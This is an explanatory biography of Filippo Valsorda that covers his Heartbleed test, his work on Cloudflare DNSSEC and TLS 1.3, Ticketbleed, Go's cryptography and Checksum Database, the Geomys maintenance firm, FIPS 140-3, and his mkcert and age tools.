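# Filippo Valsorda: cryptography engineer, Go security lead and independent maintainer

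## Who is Filippo Valsorda, and how did the Heartbleed test and Cloudflare start his career?

Filippo Valsorda is an Italian cryptography engineer and open-source maintainer. He looks after the cryptography packages in the standard library of Go, a programming language that began at Google. He first became widely known for a web page he put up in April 2014, where anyone could enter a site's address to check whether it had the Heartbleed bug.

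Valsorda outlines his career on his own site. In autumn 2013 he attended the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers in New York. He then worked until 2017 at Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between websites and their visitors. From 2018 to 2022 he was at Google, where he led security for Go. Since then he has been independent, and client companies pay him to maintain open-source software. A maintainer reviews the changes other people propose to a software project, fixes bugs, handles security reports and publishes releases.

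### Keys, certificates and TLS

Much of this work concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts and authenticates web connections (the "s" in https). TLS depends on pairs of keys. The owner shares the public key and keeps the private key secret. Only the private key can produce a signature, which anyone with the public key can check.

The browser also has to check that the public key belongs to the site. It does this with a certificate, a file that states which site a key belongs to and is signed by a certificate authority, an organization whose signature browsers accept. When a browser connects, the server sends the certificate and a fresh signature made with its private key. The browser checks both, and the two sides agree on a temporary shared key that encrypts everything afterwards. Anyone who copies the private key can therefore pose as the site.

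### The Heartbleed bug

In 2014 a large part of the web used OpenSSL, an open-source library, for TLS. Ristic explained in *SSL Labs Test for the Heartbleed Attack* that a coding error had shipped with version 1.0.1 in March 2012. The error was in a rarely used feature called the heartbeat, in which one side of a connection sends a short message and the other returns it to show that the connection is still alive.

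A heartbeat request has one byte for its type, two bytes that state the length of the content, the content itself, and at least 16 bytes of padding. OpenSSL used the stated length to decide how much to copy into the reply, without checking how much content had arrived. If an attacker sends the four letters "bird" but states a length of 500, the server copies 500 bytes starting at "bird", so the reply contains those four letters and the 496 bytes that follow them in memory. Two bytes can express numbers up to 65,535, so a single request could extract about 64 KB, and the attacker could send more requests. A corrected server drops the request because one with 500 bytes of content must be at least 519 bytes long, and only 23 arrived.

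Server memory can hold passwords, page contents and the private key. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) ranked the loss of the private key as by far the worst outcome and noted that the attack leaves no trace. Some people doubted at first that the attack would expose a key. Cloudflare set up a vulnerable site as a challenge, and its *Certificate Revocation and Heartbleed* (2014) reported on 12 April that several people had extracted the site's private key. Besides patching, operators therefore had to replace the key and certificate and revoke the old certificate.

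### A hundred lines of code and 200 million tests

Valsorda started by reading OpenSSL's fix, saw that the problem was with a length, and consulted the heartbeat standard for the rest. According to his slides, *The Heartbleed test adventure @ Hack.lu 2014*, the testing program consisted of a 66-line wrapper and a 12-line patch to crypto/tls, Go's TLS package. He had to patch the package because it did not support heartbeats and so could not send a malformed one. A 26-line Python web interface called the program for each request, bringing the total to 104 lines, excluding a static page with a text box for visitors.

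The program tested a server by exploiting Heartbleed on a small scale, not by checking version numbers. It connected to the server, sent a heartbeat with a false length and retrieved around 80 bytes of memory, which the page then displayed as proof.

The test's first visitors worked in the industry. Press coverage then brought a wider public, and other developers built browser extensions that queried the test automatically. Valsorda counted 203,190,914 tests in the first 14 days, an average of about 168 a second. He replaced the Python part with servers written entirely in Go, running on 40 rented Amazon machines behind a load balancer. A cache kept each result for an hour so that the servers did not test popular sites repeatedly. He logged only the results, ran no advertising or analytics, and declined to publish a list of vulnerable sites because people had trusted him with information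 about their systems.

The rush also produced the test's worst fault. When connections timed out under heavy load, the page showed green, meaning safe. Valsorda apologised, added machines and rewrote the test so that green required positive evidence. A red result was much more dependable because it came with a piece of the server's memory. He still got steady reports of unaffected servers turning red once or twice, and advised people to look for three red results in a row.

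The Guardian's *Heartbleed* (2014) reported that the London consultancy Hut3 had found 95% of the popular checkers unreliable. Most of them had borrowed the same demonstration code, which tried only one version of TLS and offered about 51 of at least 318 possible sets of algorithms. If the server refused, the checker reported it as not vulnerable. Slow connections also led to false reports that servers were safe. Valsorda's program used Go's TLS code instead, but for a while it made the same mistake when connections timed out, so operators whose servers had passed during that period had reason to test again.

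### Was it right to read other people's memory?

Visitors could enter the address of any server, including one they didn't own. If the server was vulnerable, the test took 80 bytes of its memory without the owner's permission and showed them to the visitor. That was far less than the 64 KB a Heartbleed request could leak, but nobody could choose which bytes came back.

Lawyers and security researchers objected at once. BGR's *Trying To Protect Yourself From Heartbleed Could Land You In Jail* reported researcher David Litchfield's view that checking a site for Heartbleed without permission broke Britain's Computer Misuse Act. A calmer analysis in a law journal, *Can CSIRTs Lawfully Scan for Vulnerabilities?* (2014), reached much the same conclusion. It argued that someone who connects a service to the internet implicitly authorises uses related to the service's intended function, which include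 sending an email or visiting a website but probably not testing for Heartbleed.

There was also a technical objection, because it turned out that testers could find the bug without exploiting it. Ivan Ristić's SSL Labs test, released in the same week, retrieved no server data. On 12 April the engineer David Chan published another method in Mozilla's *Testing for Heartbleed vulnerability without exploiting the server* (2014), where he called memory retrieval invasive and warned that it might expose sensitive data or crash the service. Chan's test gives the content's true length but leaves out the padding. In the earlier example of "bird", with a stated length of four, the whole message is 7 bytes. A corrected server requires at least 19 bytes even for empty content, so it does not reply. A vulnerable server sends back only the content that the tester sent. This method is somewhat more likely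 to give a false alarm if a server runs some other library that supports heartbeats and handles padding in the old way, though Chan thought that unlikely.

In his FAQ, Valsorda told server operators that the test was completely safe and "will do nothing to your systems if you have patched". That is true, but the complaint was about unpatched servers. A better defence for testing those is that the test gave proof when many checkers gave only guesses, and that it was running days before Chan's method appeared, though this defence is weaker once a safe method was available. Valsorda closed the public test in March 2019 and directed visitors to his command-line tool or to SSL Labs.

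### DNSSEC at Cloudflare

By October 2014 Valsorda was on Cloudflare's security team. One of his projects there involved the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into the numeric addresses of servers. Ordinary DNS answers are unsigned, so someone on the network path can alter them. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures. A speaker's biography in Sourcegraph's *Encrypting the Internet with Go* describes him as the main developer of Cloudflare's DNS server, which is written in Go, and as the author of its DNSSEC code.

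DNSSEC operators usually sign every record in advance. Cloudflare generated many answers on request, in 34 data centres, so it had to sign them live. Valsorda (2015) explained in *DNSSEC live signing at scale* that the awkward case is the answer "no such name". A conventional server proves it by signing a statement that nothing exists between two neighbouring names. The server must look up those neighbours and needs a further signed statement to rule out a catch-all entry. Anyone who keeps asking can eventually list every name in the domain.

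Cloudflare's solution, which Valsorda called "black lies", was to answer queries for nonexistent names with a signed statement that the name exists but has no record of the requested type. The visitor fails to connect either way, but the server skips the lookup, reveals no neighbouring names and sends one signed denial instead of two. In a comparison by Cloudflare, such an answer took 357 bytes, against 1,096 for a conventional one from ietf.org. The company opened DNSSEC to all its customers in November 2015 and was soon signing 56.9 billion sets of records a day.

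### A shorter handshake: TLS 1.3

Valsorda then moved on to TLS 1.3, which was still a draft. In version 1.2, the handshake, the exchange in which browser and server agree on a key, takes two round trips. The browser lists the algorithms it supports. The server picks one and sends its certificate, a signature and a "key share", a public value used to compute the common key. The browser returns its own key share, and each side computes the key. Once the server sends a final confirmation, the browser can request the page. If a round trip takes 100 milliseconds, the browser waits 200 milliseconds before sending that request.

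In TLS 1.3, the browser's first message includes a key share for the algorithm the server is most likely to choose. The server can compute the key immediately, and its first reply completes its half of the handshake. The browser sends its request after 100 milliseconds. If the browser guessed wrong, the server asks for a different share, which adds a round trip.

TLS 1.3 can be even faster for returning visitors. At the end of a connection, the server may give the browser a session ticket, an encrypted packet of key material to present next time. With a ticket, the browser can send its request in the first message, without waiting for the handshake. However, an attacker may be able to replay that request. In *An overview of TLS 1.3 and Q&A*, Valsorda gives the example of an attacker who records an encrypted request that sends Filippo $50 and transmits it 100 more times without decrypting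 it. Servers therefore have to limit which requests they accept this way. The code he showed in *Encrypting the Internet with Go @ GopherCon 2017* let through simple page requests with no parameters and made everything else wait for the full handshake.

TLS 1.3 also removed several weak ciphers and the old RSA key exchange, in which the browser encrypted the shared key with the server's permanent public key. Anyone who had recorded such traffic and later obtained the server's private key could read all of it. Sullivan, in *A Detailed Look at RFC 8446 (a.k.a. TLS 1.3)*, named Heartbleed as one way to get that key. Valsorda described the removals as a change of attitude. He said earlier committees had accepted any proposal that made sense, and gave the heartbeat as an example of the result.

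Cloudflare built its experimental version of TLS 1.3 on Go's crypto/tls, the library the team felt most confident modifying. In *Deploying TLS 1.3*, a talk he gave with his colleague Nick Sullivan, Valsorda said that this library "unsurprisingly wasn't OpenSSL". Browsers followed different drafts of the standard, so the team tested every change against all of them. By the end of 2016 the code was handling around 700 requests a second. Cloudflare called it the first wide server deployment of the protocol, and hired the security firm NCC Group to audit the code. NCC's Scott Stender reported in *NCC Group's Cryptography Services audits our Go TLS 1.3 stack* that the two-week audit found a small number of issues, all of which Cloudflare fixed. The team planned to contribute the work back to Go, and Valsorda later did so while working at Google.

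### Ticketbleed

This familiarity with Go's TLS code led Valsorda to Ticketbleed. In 2016 a customer of Railgun, a Cloudflare product written in Go, reported connections that failed with an "unexpected message" error. The connections passed through a load balancer made by F5. A colleague could not reproduce the fault with a simple connection. Valsorda recounts in *Finding Ticketbleed* that the two of them went through the recorded traffic and noticed that the fault appeared only when the client presented a session ticket.

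A client that presents a ticket also sends a session ID of up to 32 bytes, and a server that accepts the ticket must return the same ID. Go sent a 16-byte ID, but the F5 server returned 32 bytes. Because the two didn't match, Go treated the ticket as refused, while the server proceeded as if it had accepted the ticket.

The 16 extra bytes were all zeros at first, and Valsorda was ready to dismiss them as another compatibility quirk. Then another attempt returned extra bytes that contained leftover memory. An attacker who sent a one-byte ID would receive 31 bytes of memory per request, so matching a single Heartbleed reply would take over 2,000 requests. Browsers had never triggered the leak because they all send 32-byte IDs, which leave no room for extra bytes. INCIBE's *CVE-2016-9244* (2017) records that an attacker could obtain session IDs from other people's connections, and possibly other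 data, and that the flaw affected only machines with the non-default session tickets option enabled.

Valsorda reported the flaw privately to F5 on 26 October 2016, with a disclosure deadline of 90 days plus a 15-day grace period, and the details became public in February 2017. To learn how common the flaw was, he again had to probe other people's servers. He sent 31-byte IDs so that each vulnerable machine leaked only one byte. He stopped an early scan after finding two vulnerable sites among the first thousand, to avoid revealing the flaw before F5 had a fix. The completed scan found 949 vulnerable hosts on one list of the million most popular sites and 1,602 on another.

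## What did he do for Go, and who pays for that work now?

In 2018, Valsorda joined the Go team at Google, where he handled security reports like the one he had sent to F5. According to the biography for his talk *Securing the Software Supply Chain* (2020), he was the Go project's primary security coordinator and was responsible for the cryptography packages in its standard library. He also added TLS 1.3 to the library in Go 1.12.

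He writes on GitHub, where his username is FiloSottile, that he was in charge of the Go Security team, but in the Open Source Stories interview *The peculiarities of security maintainership with Filippo Valsorda*, he said he had headed it "at times" between 2018 and 2022. The team built the Go Vulnerability Database and added fuzzing to Go's standard tools. Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of mutated inputs to see which ones break it.

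### Fewer choices for developers

A cipher suite is a combination of algorithms that a TLS server can pick from the browser's list. Most server software let operators set the order of preference. Valsorda explains in *From the Go Blog* that this once made sense, because ciphers broke often and operators could change a setting faster than they could install a patch. In 2011 an attack on one family of ciphers led operators to switch to another cipher, RC4. By 2013 RC4 was broken too, and they switched back. Many then left their settings unreviewed for years.

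Since version 1.17, released in 2021, Go has ignored the developer's order of cipher suites and used its own. It first prefers suites that keep recorded traffic safe if someone later steals the server's key, then modern encryption modes over older ones that are hard to implement safely. It uses the weakest ciphers only if the two sides share nothing better. The last rules concern speed. For example, if a phone has no hardware support for the AES cipher, a Go server picks ChaCha20Poly1305, which runs well without such support.

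Developers can still disable individual suites in TLS 1.2 and earlier, since only they know whether they need to serve old devices. They can't configure the suites in TLS 1.3, because all of them are secure. Mozilla offers a tool that writes cipher settings for server operators, which Valsorda said "is great, and it should not exist". A drawback of his approach is that a bad choice by Go's maintainers affects every Go program at once, but he argues that everyone has to install Go's security fixes anyway.

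### The Checksum Database

Go programs are built largely from modules, packages of code that other people publish, often on GitHub. Each version has a label such as v1.5.2, but whoever controls the account can move the label to different code. Go already partly defended against this. The first time a developer downloaded a module version, the go command recorded a hash of it in a file called go.sum. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the code changes. Later downloads had to match the recorded hash, but nothing checked the first download.

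Cox and Valsorda (2019), in *Proposal*, set out to close that gap. They defined a download as correct if it is the same code that everyone else gets. The Checksum Database, which Google runs, works like this:

1. The go command downloads a module version and computes its hash.
2. If go.sum already lists that version, the command compares the two hashes and does not contact the database. If not, it asks the database for the hash.
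3. If the database has never seen the version, it downloads the code itself, computes the hash and adds it to a transparency log, a public record that can only grow.
4. The database returns the hash along with a signed summary of the whole log.
5. The go command checks that the hash is in the log and that the log still contains everything it held at the last visit. If the hash also matches the download, the command writes it to go.sum. If any check fails, the command stops with an error.

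The checks in the last step rely on a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Suppose the log holds four records, A, B, C and D, and H is the hash function:

```
a = H(A)      b = H(B)      c = H(C)      d = H(D)
ab = H(a, b)                cd = H(c, d)
              root = H(ab, cd)
```

The database signs the root. A developer checking record C can compute its hash, c, and needs only two more hashes, d and ab. The go command combines c with d to get cd, then combines ab with cd to get the root. If the result equals the signed root, this inclusion proof shows that C is in the log. A forger would need to find a false record that led to the same root, which is computationally infeasible.

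Proofs stay short as the log grows, because doubling the log adds only one hash to each proof. Cox and Valsorda estimated there were about 3 million module versions in 2019, which would mean 22 hashes per proof. A log of 100 million versions would need 27.

The tree also shows whether anyone has rewritten the log. If records E and F are added to the log, the new root is H(old root, ef), where ef combines their two hashes. The go command stores the old root, so it needs only ef to confirm that the first four records are unchanged. In practice, it downloads blocks of hashes and assembles the proofs itself.

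The system catches a moved version label, a code host that sends one customer different code, and a tampered copy from a proxy. It also constrains Google as the operator. A dishonest operator could show a victim a separate log with a false entry, but would have to keep showing that log to the victim and to nobody else. One slip would leave the victim with two contradictory signed roots, proving the fraud.

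Valsorda concedes in *go.sum Is Not a Lockfile* that this protection is weaker on the temporary machines many companies use for automated builds, because they start with no record of earlier roots. The go.sum file helps there, since it is stored with the source code and already contains the hashes.

Cox and Valsorda also considered having three or five organizations vouch for each module by majority vote, but rejected this as more expensive and no better at revealing an attack. Their own design reduces privacy because it reveals to Google's server which new modules a developer requests. A badly configured computer can also send it the names of a company's private modules. A company can avoid this by using a proxy or keeping its own copy of the log, which Cox and Valsorda estimated would take up 20 GB for 100 million versions.

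The database can't detect whether code was malicious when its author published it. An attacker once published a malicious fake version of BoltDB, a database module, and then replaced the code on GitHub with a harmless version. The database worked as designed, but it didn't protect Go users, who kept receiving the malicious original while anyone who reviewed the module on GitHub saw harmless code. In *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules*, Valsorda blames this mismatch on GitHub's web pages, which do not show verified module code. He has built a viewer that helps reviewers by showing the code Go downloads, but it still relies on Google's copy without checking the log.

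Other parts of Go limit the damage from a malicious release. In *How Go Mitigates Supply Chain Attacks*, Valsorda (2022) points out that a program keeps its existing module versions until a developer changes them, and that downloading or building a module does not run its code. He still calls every dependency "unavoidably a trust relationship".

### Why he left Google

By late 2021 Valsorda had decided that the usual ways of paying for open source did not work. In *Professional maintainers*, Valsorda (2021) gave the example of ua-parser-js, a JavaScript package that attackers had hijacked that autumn. The project had raised $41.61 in donations on one funding site. Log4j, a logging library, had a flaw that affected companies as large as Apple, and the maintainer who had just patched it had three sponsors on GitHub.

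Volunteers' lives also change, and nobody can oblige them to do the dull parts of the job. A large company can give maintainers a salary, but as a project becomes popular, its workload grows while its value to the company stays about the same. The team struggles to get more people, and its members burn out and leave.

In *How to pay professional maintainers* (March 2022), he argued that grants make maintainers waste time writing proposals, and that funders tend to pay for new features, which add to the code that someone has to maintain. A one-off payment also doesn't cover the following year's work. He wanted companies to keep paying maintainers a professional rate for maintenance, and to base renewals on past work.

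He left Google in May 2022 and resumed his Go work independently in September. In February 2023, in *I'm Now a Full-Time Professional Open Source Maintainer*, he reported six clients and an income equal to his pay at Google. He explained in a footnote that his Google pay had varied widely because it was largely in shares. He was now earning far less than in 2021, when the share price was at a record high, but more than he would have made by staying through 2022.

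### What a retainer buys

Each client signs a continuing contract at one of three levels, all of which cost between $10,000 and $99,999 a year in 2023. The client gets some assurance that software it depends on will stay maintained, and can contact Valsorda directly. The contract includes no support hours and no promised features. Valsorda meets the client's engineers, learns how they use his code and consults them before he changes something that affects them. At the highest level, he also advises on cryptography and security more generally.

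A company could instead hire its own experts. Valsorda estimates that it would need two or three senior engineers, so that the knowledge remains when one leaves, at a cost of about a million dollars a year. This comparison overstates the retainer's value, because full-time staff would do much more than an occasional adviser. It is more persuasive for a company that needs an expert only a few times a year.

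*On Paying Open Source Maintainers* (2021), a critical reply to his 2021 essay, said the idea was basically the playbook behind Red Hat, a company that built its business on open-source software. It also called it puzzling that maintainers should send large companies largely unsolicited invoices and expect them to pay. Valsorda's experience supported the second criticism, since each contract took weeks of pitching to decision makers. He compared the process to selling business software and hired a part-time assistant to keep track of it.

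### Geomys

In July 2024 he turned the practice into a firm, Geomys, named after a genus of gophers. He introduced three colleagues in *Geomys, a blueprint for a sustainable open source maintenance firm*. Nicola Murino maintains Go's package for SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote machines. Dominik Honnef maintains Staticcheck, which finds mistakes in Go code, and Matilde Dal Zilio runs the administration. Geomys now also lists Daniel McCarney, who came to help with cryptography, and Daniel Morsing, who works on Go's compiler.

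Clients pay one fee for all the projects, so that smaller ones get a share. The maintainers receive a guaranteed income and a cut of future revenue growth, which they negotiate individually. They keep the copyright in their code and control of their projects, and can leave at any time. The firm has taken no outside investment.

Geomys started with eight named clients. In early 2026 Valsorda named four funders: Ava Labs, Teleport, Tailscale and Sentry. All but Sentry were among the original eight, so five of the original clients had dropped off the list in under two years. In 2024 he had written that he was surprised by how few clients had left. The list may not include everyone who pays, and the firm has since added income from compliance work, but losing one of four main funders would hurt the firm more than losing one of eight.

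The retainers also pay for work on projects outside the firm's usual set when their maintainers disappear. Valsorda describes two cases in *Maintainers of Last Resort*. The first was bluemonday, which removes dangerous code from text that users submit to websites. Its only maintainer announced in late 2023 that he could no longer do the work unpaid, and Geomys took it over during 2024. Programs that used bluemonday did not have to change.

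The case of gorilla/csrf, a package that defends against cross-site request forgery, was harder. In such an attack, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in. Geomys found a flaw in the package and reported it on 18 April 2025, but nobody answered, and past maintainers did not reply to an offer to take over. So Valsorda and his colleagues wrote a replacement. Modern browsers indicate in each request whether it came from another site, so the server can reject forgeries without the secret tokens the old package used. The replacement became part of Go 1.25 in August 2025, and Valsorda disclosed the flaw the day after that release. He also supplied a version for developers who could not upgrade yet.

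### FIPS 140-3

The firm's largest recent project concerns FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptography. To comply, a program must use approved algorithms from a government-validated module and run on a type of machine covered by the testing. Go's *FIPS 140-3 Compliance* advises anyone who doesn't need to comply to leave FIPS 140-3 mode off.

Go developers who needed validated cryptography used to rely on an unsupported mode that replaced Go's cryptography with a module called BoringCrypto. That mode called C code, which made programs harder to build and exposed them to memory errors like the one behind Heartbleed. For Go 1.24, Valsorda and his colleagues instead gathered Go's own approved algorithms into a module and submitted it for validation. Existing programs can use the new module without code changes.

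Compliance can make software less secure, and *The 2025 Go Cryptography State of the Union* (Valsorda, 2025) gives random numbers as an example. The safest source is the operating system, which can detect when someone has copied a virtual machine. A program that runs its own generator can't, so two copies might produce the same "random" key. The standard requires an approved generator, and the operating system's isn't approved. Go therefore runs an approved one and mixes in fresh bytes from the operating system every time. Geomys paid for tests on several platforms that had no sponsor, and some of the test machines, including Valsorda's router, were in his home.

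The first version of the module received its certificate in spring 2026, more than a year after the code shipped. The second was still under review that autumn, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

The module is free, but Geomys charges $86,000 a year for a package that includes certificates in the customer's own name, and up to $10,000 for a smaller package with documents for auditors. Geomys says its customers include several Fortune 100 companies. According to sec-certs' *Cisco Go Cryptographic Module based on the Geomys Go Cryptographic Module*, Cisco has held a certificate for a module based on the Geomys one since June 2026. A company that needs a certificate to make a sale has a much more pressing reason to pay than one that only wants its software maintained.

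### Go's cryptography now

Valsorda and his Geomys colleagues still maintain the cryptography packages together with Google's Go team, so Google continues to pay for part of the work. Google also paid for an outside audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits' *Go Crypto Libraries* (2025) lists one low-severity issue and five informational ones. *Go Cryptography Security Audit* (Shoemaker and Valsorda, 2025) explains that the low-severity issue was in the old BoringCrypto mode. The result is very good for the basic algorithms, but the audit did not cover protocols such as TLS.

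The maintainers have also improved their own tests. Some of Go's fastest code does arithmetic on very large numbers in pieces and carries a digit from one piece to the next, as in multiplication on paper. A test can run every line and still miss a faulty carry if the carry is zero each time. The maintainers now break each carry on purpose and rerun the tests. If the tests still pass, none of them checks that carry, so someone has to write a better test.

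Since version 1.24, Go has also protected TLS connections by default against future quantum computers, which attackers could use to decrypt traffic recorded today. Go combines an established key exchange method with ML-KEM, a newer one meant to resist quantum computers, so an attacker would have to break both. Developers can turn this off, but they can no longer choose the order in which Go prefers key exchange methods.

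Post-quantum signatures are less urgent, because nobody can use a future quantum computer to forge a signature today. They are also large. Valsorda counts five signatures in a typical website connection, so at about 2 KB each, they would add about 10 KB. Go 1.27, released in August 2026, supports one such scheme, ML-DSA, in its certificate and TLS code.

Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) described TLS profiles as still under discussion. With a profile, a developer would state a goal, such as broad compatibility, and Go would choose all the settings. Valsorda has since proposed a Go package for passkeys, which let people log in without a password.

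### Can other maintainers do the same?

Valsorda wants others to copy his model, but in 2023 he was not ready to recommend that anyone "drop everything" to try it. He acknowledged that he had an extensive personal network and enough money to take the risk safely. He also chose first clients that he could reach through that network and that already understood open source. However, later maintainers can borrow from the contracts and sales pitch that he had to invent.

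Even the smallest contract Valsorda could have meant by "five figures" would bring in about 240 times as much in a year as ua-parser-js had raised in total, according to the donation figures he collected. This is good evidence that donations fail, but it doesn't show that the maintainer of ua-parser-js could have sold a retainer. Valsorda's own test is whether a company would need months of engineering time to replace the software. Go's cryptography packages easily pass that test, but a small package that identifies web browsers probably doesn't, even if millions of people use it.

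Valsorda started Geomys for maintainers who can't or don't want to run a business. The firm finds clients while they keep working on their projects, and four people besides Valsorda now work this way. All of them depend on contracts that grew out of his reputation, so it would be a harder test of the model if someone else started a similar firm for another programming language.

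## How do mkcert and age work, and what are their limits?

Besides his work on Go, Valsorda writes small tools. The two best known are mkcert, which lets developers use HTTPS on their own computers, and age, which encrypts files.

### mkcert

Developers usually test a website on their own computer, at the address "localhost", before publishing it. Every computer uses that name for itself, so nobody can prove they own it, and public certificate authorities (CAs) do not certify it. Many developers therefore test over plain http. Valsorda writes in *mkcert* that this causes problems, because browsers reserve more and more features for secure pages, and a page that loads some parts over http can work in testing and then break on the live https site.

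A developer can make a certificate that vouches for itself, but browsers respond to those with a warning. The approach in mkcert, which Willison (2018), in *mkcert*, was recommending by June 2018, is to run a private CA on the developer's own machine:

1. The developer runs `mkcert -install`. The program creates a CA, which consists of a key pair and a root certificate.
2. It adds the root certificate to the computer's trust stores, the lists of CAs that the operating system and browsers accept. Firefox has its own list, so mkcert updates that too.
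3. The developer runs `mkcert localhost`, or gives any other names. The program creates a new key pair and signs a certificate for those names with the CA's private key.
4. The developer's web server presents the certificate. The browser recognises the CA's signature and shows the page as secure.

The program never checks who owns a name. This is normally harmless, because no other computer trusts the CA.

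The CA's private key is dangerous if stolen because the developer's machine trusts the CA for every name, including those of banks and email providers. The key is a file on the developer's disk, and an attacker who copies it can sign a certificate for any of those names. If the attacker also controls the network, for example by running the Wi-Fi in a café, the developer's browser will accept a fake bank site without a warning. Other people are at risk only if they installed the same CA, so when a team shares one, a single stolen key exposes all its machines. The key of a single localhost certificate would be far less useful to an attacker, since it works only for the names in that certificate.

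Valsorda deliberately kept mkcert narrow and advises against using it to run a company's internal certificate authority. He planned one last feature, a local server for ACME, the protocol that websites use to get certificates automatically from authorities such as Let's Encrypt. It would have let developers use the same setup for testing and for the live site. mkcert's *Releases* still listed the server as future work when he temporarily backdated new certificates to 1 June 2019 to keep them working on that year's version of macOS.

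### Why he gave up on PGP

PGP is an encryption standard from the 1990s that most people use through GnuPG, or gpg. A PGP key can encrypt files and email, sign messages and software, and sign other people's keys. The signatures on keys form the "web of trust". If Alice trusts Bob and Bob has signed Carol's key, Alice has some reason to believe the key is Carol's.

In December 2016 Valsorda announced in *I'm giving up on PGP* that he would no longer keep a long-term PGP key. He had stored master keys offline, gone to key-signing parties on several continents and once travelled two hours by train for a signature. Yet he received at most two encrypted emails a year and had never managed to verify a key through the web of trust. He was almost sure that everyone who wrote to him had taken a shortcut, or would have if asked. For example, they might take the best-looking key from a public server,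 accept a new key because a reply said it was his, or resend a message unencrypted when he gave an excuse such as travel.

His main complaint was that a long-term key is only as safe as its owner's worst security practice over the life of the key. Owners also collect signatures on the key and print its fingerprint on business cards, which makes it hard to replace, so they keep using keys they have started to doubt. Anyone who steals the key can read years of old messages. He moved most of his conversations to Signal and WhatsApp, where changing keys is easier.

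Schneier (2016), in *Giving Up on PGP*, praised the essay and called PGP more trouble than it was worth. Botha (2016), in *PGP Never Gonna Give You Up*, shared many of the complaints but thought signing messages with a long-term key was too important to abandon. Botha has a point, because a messaging app does not replace a signature that a stranger can check years later.

In *Replace PGP With an HTTPS Form*, Valsorda called PGP a "rusty old Swiss Army knife" and argued for replacing it with a small, separate tool for each job, with few options to get wrong. For example, Signify or minisign can sign software releases, and Signal can carry messages. He drew on his job at Google, where the Go project published a PGP key for security reports. All the interesting reports arrived unencrypted, and the key was once expired for eight months before anyone noticed. He made an exception for Debian, a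 Linux project whose developers actually use a web of trust.

*A simple file encryption tool & format* (Valsorda and Cartwright-Cox, 2019) proposed age because no small tool encrypted ordinary files well. The first stable version followed in September 2021. The tool leaves out signatures, the web of trust and nearly all settings. A public key is a 62-character string that people can paste into a chat, but they have to check for themselves that they have the right one.

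Exchanging age keys is harder for people who don't already know each other. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda described a service he built in 2025 to look up age keys by email address. A dishonest operator could hand out a false key, so the server records every key in a transparency log, much like Go's Checksum Database. The log holds scrambled forms of the addresses and keys to keep users' email addresses private, but address owners can list every key the server has ever recorded for them. At least two of three "witnesses" must also sign each new state of the log, which makes it harder for the operator to show different logs to different people. Geomys runs the server and one of the witnesses, and two outside groups run the others. Valsorda added that age is "not really meant to encrypt messages to strangers".

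### Inside an age file

An age file has a header that holds the keys and a payload that holds the encrypted content. According to the specification on C2SP, a site for cryptographic specifications, age first generates a random 16-byte file key, which it never uses for another file.

Next, age encrypts a copy of the file key for each recipient. It generates a one-off key pair and uses a method called X25519, in which two people can reach the same secret from opposite sides:

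```
G = a fixed point on an elliptic curve, known to everyone
e = one-off private key          E = e × G (one-off public key)
r = recipient's private key      R = r × G (recipient's public key)

sender computes      e × R = e × r × G
recipient computes   r × E = r × e × G     (the same point)
```

An eavesdropper who sees E and R can't feasibly work out e or r. age derives a key from E, R and the shared secret, and uses it to encrypt the file key. It writes E and the encrypted file key into the header.

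The header ends with an authentication code that depends on the file key. If an outsider adds or removes a recipient, the code no longer matches and decryption fails.

To encrypt the content, age derives a second key from the file key and 16 more random bytes. It splits the file into 64 KiB chunks and encrypts each one separately, adding a 16-byte tag that exposes any change. Each chunk's encryption also depends on its position and on whether it is the last, so reordering the chunks or cutting some off the end causes an error.

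An age program checks each chunk of a file before releasing it. If a file of many gigabytes had only a single tag at the end, the program would have to hold the whole file until it reached the tag, or release content it had not yet checked. EFAIL, an attack on encrypted email, exploited unchecked content.

Suppose Alice and Bob are the recipients of a 200 KiB file. It fills three chunks of 64 KiB, and the remaining 8 KiB go into a fourth. The encrypted file is 346 bytes larger than the original:

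| Part | Bytes added |
|---|---|
| Version line | 22 |
| Two encrypted copies of the file key, 98 bytes each | 196 |
| Header authentication code | 48 |
| Random bytes for the payload | 16 |
| Four chunk tags, 16 bytes each | 64 |
| **Total** | **346** |

Neither copy of the file key is labeled with its recipient, so Alice's program tries her private key on each. The key fails on Bob's copy but recovers the file key from hers. Bob's program recovers the same file key from his copy, and both programs decrypt the same four chunks. A third recipient would add 98 bytes, whatever the file's size. A program that needs only byte 150,000 can go straight to the third chunk.

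The design has two weaknesses. If someone cuts an encrypted file off after the second chunk, age may release the first 128 KiB before it reports the error, so a script should wait for age to finish before acting on the output. Anyone who steals a private key can also open every file encrypted to it, which was one of Valsorda's complaints about PGP. Making a new key is easy, but it doesn't protect old files that an attacker has already copied.

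### Who sent the file?

Encrypting a file with age takes only the recipient's public key, so anyone who has that key can make a valid file, and age gives the recipient no way to check who made it. An attacker without the file key can't alter part of an existing file, but can replace the whole file with a new one.

Slides from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, called this mode of encryption unsafe in 2021 and named age as a popular tool that allows it. The slides proposed an alternative, Sage, that can also use the sender's private key. Valsorda had answered a similar criticism in December 2019, writing that age was a confidentiality tool and intentionally made no claim about the sender.

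How much this matters depends on where the file is. In *age and Authenticated Encryption*, Valsorda gives the example of encrypted passwords stored next to a program's source code. An attacker who can replace the passwords can also change the code that reads them, so authenticating the passwords alone would achieve little. Authentication matters more for cloud backups. The storage company can't read the backup but could substitute another one, and the owner might restore it and run malicious code.

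The usual advice is to add a separate signing tool, but combining signing with encryption is tricky. If Alice encrypts a file and then signs it, an attacker can replace her signature with their own and appear to be the author of a file they can't read. If she signs the file first and then encrypts it for Bob, he can decrypt it and encrypt it again for Carol with Alice's signature still inside. Carol may then think Alice sent it to her.

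When age encrypts a file, the recipient's public key goes into the calculation that protects the file key, so nobody can make a valid file without knowing that public key. In 2022 Valsorda proposed using this property to prevent forgery. If the owner of a backup keeps the "public" key secret, the storage company can't forge a replacement. Because a secret "public" key is confusing, he suggested a new type of key called "authkey", which users would know to keep private.

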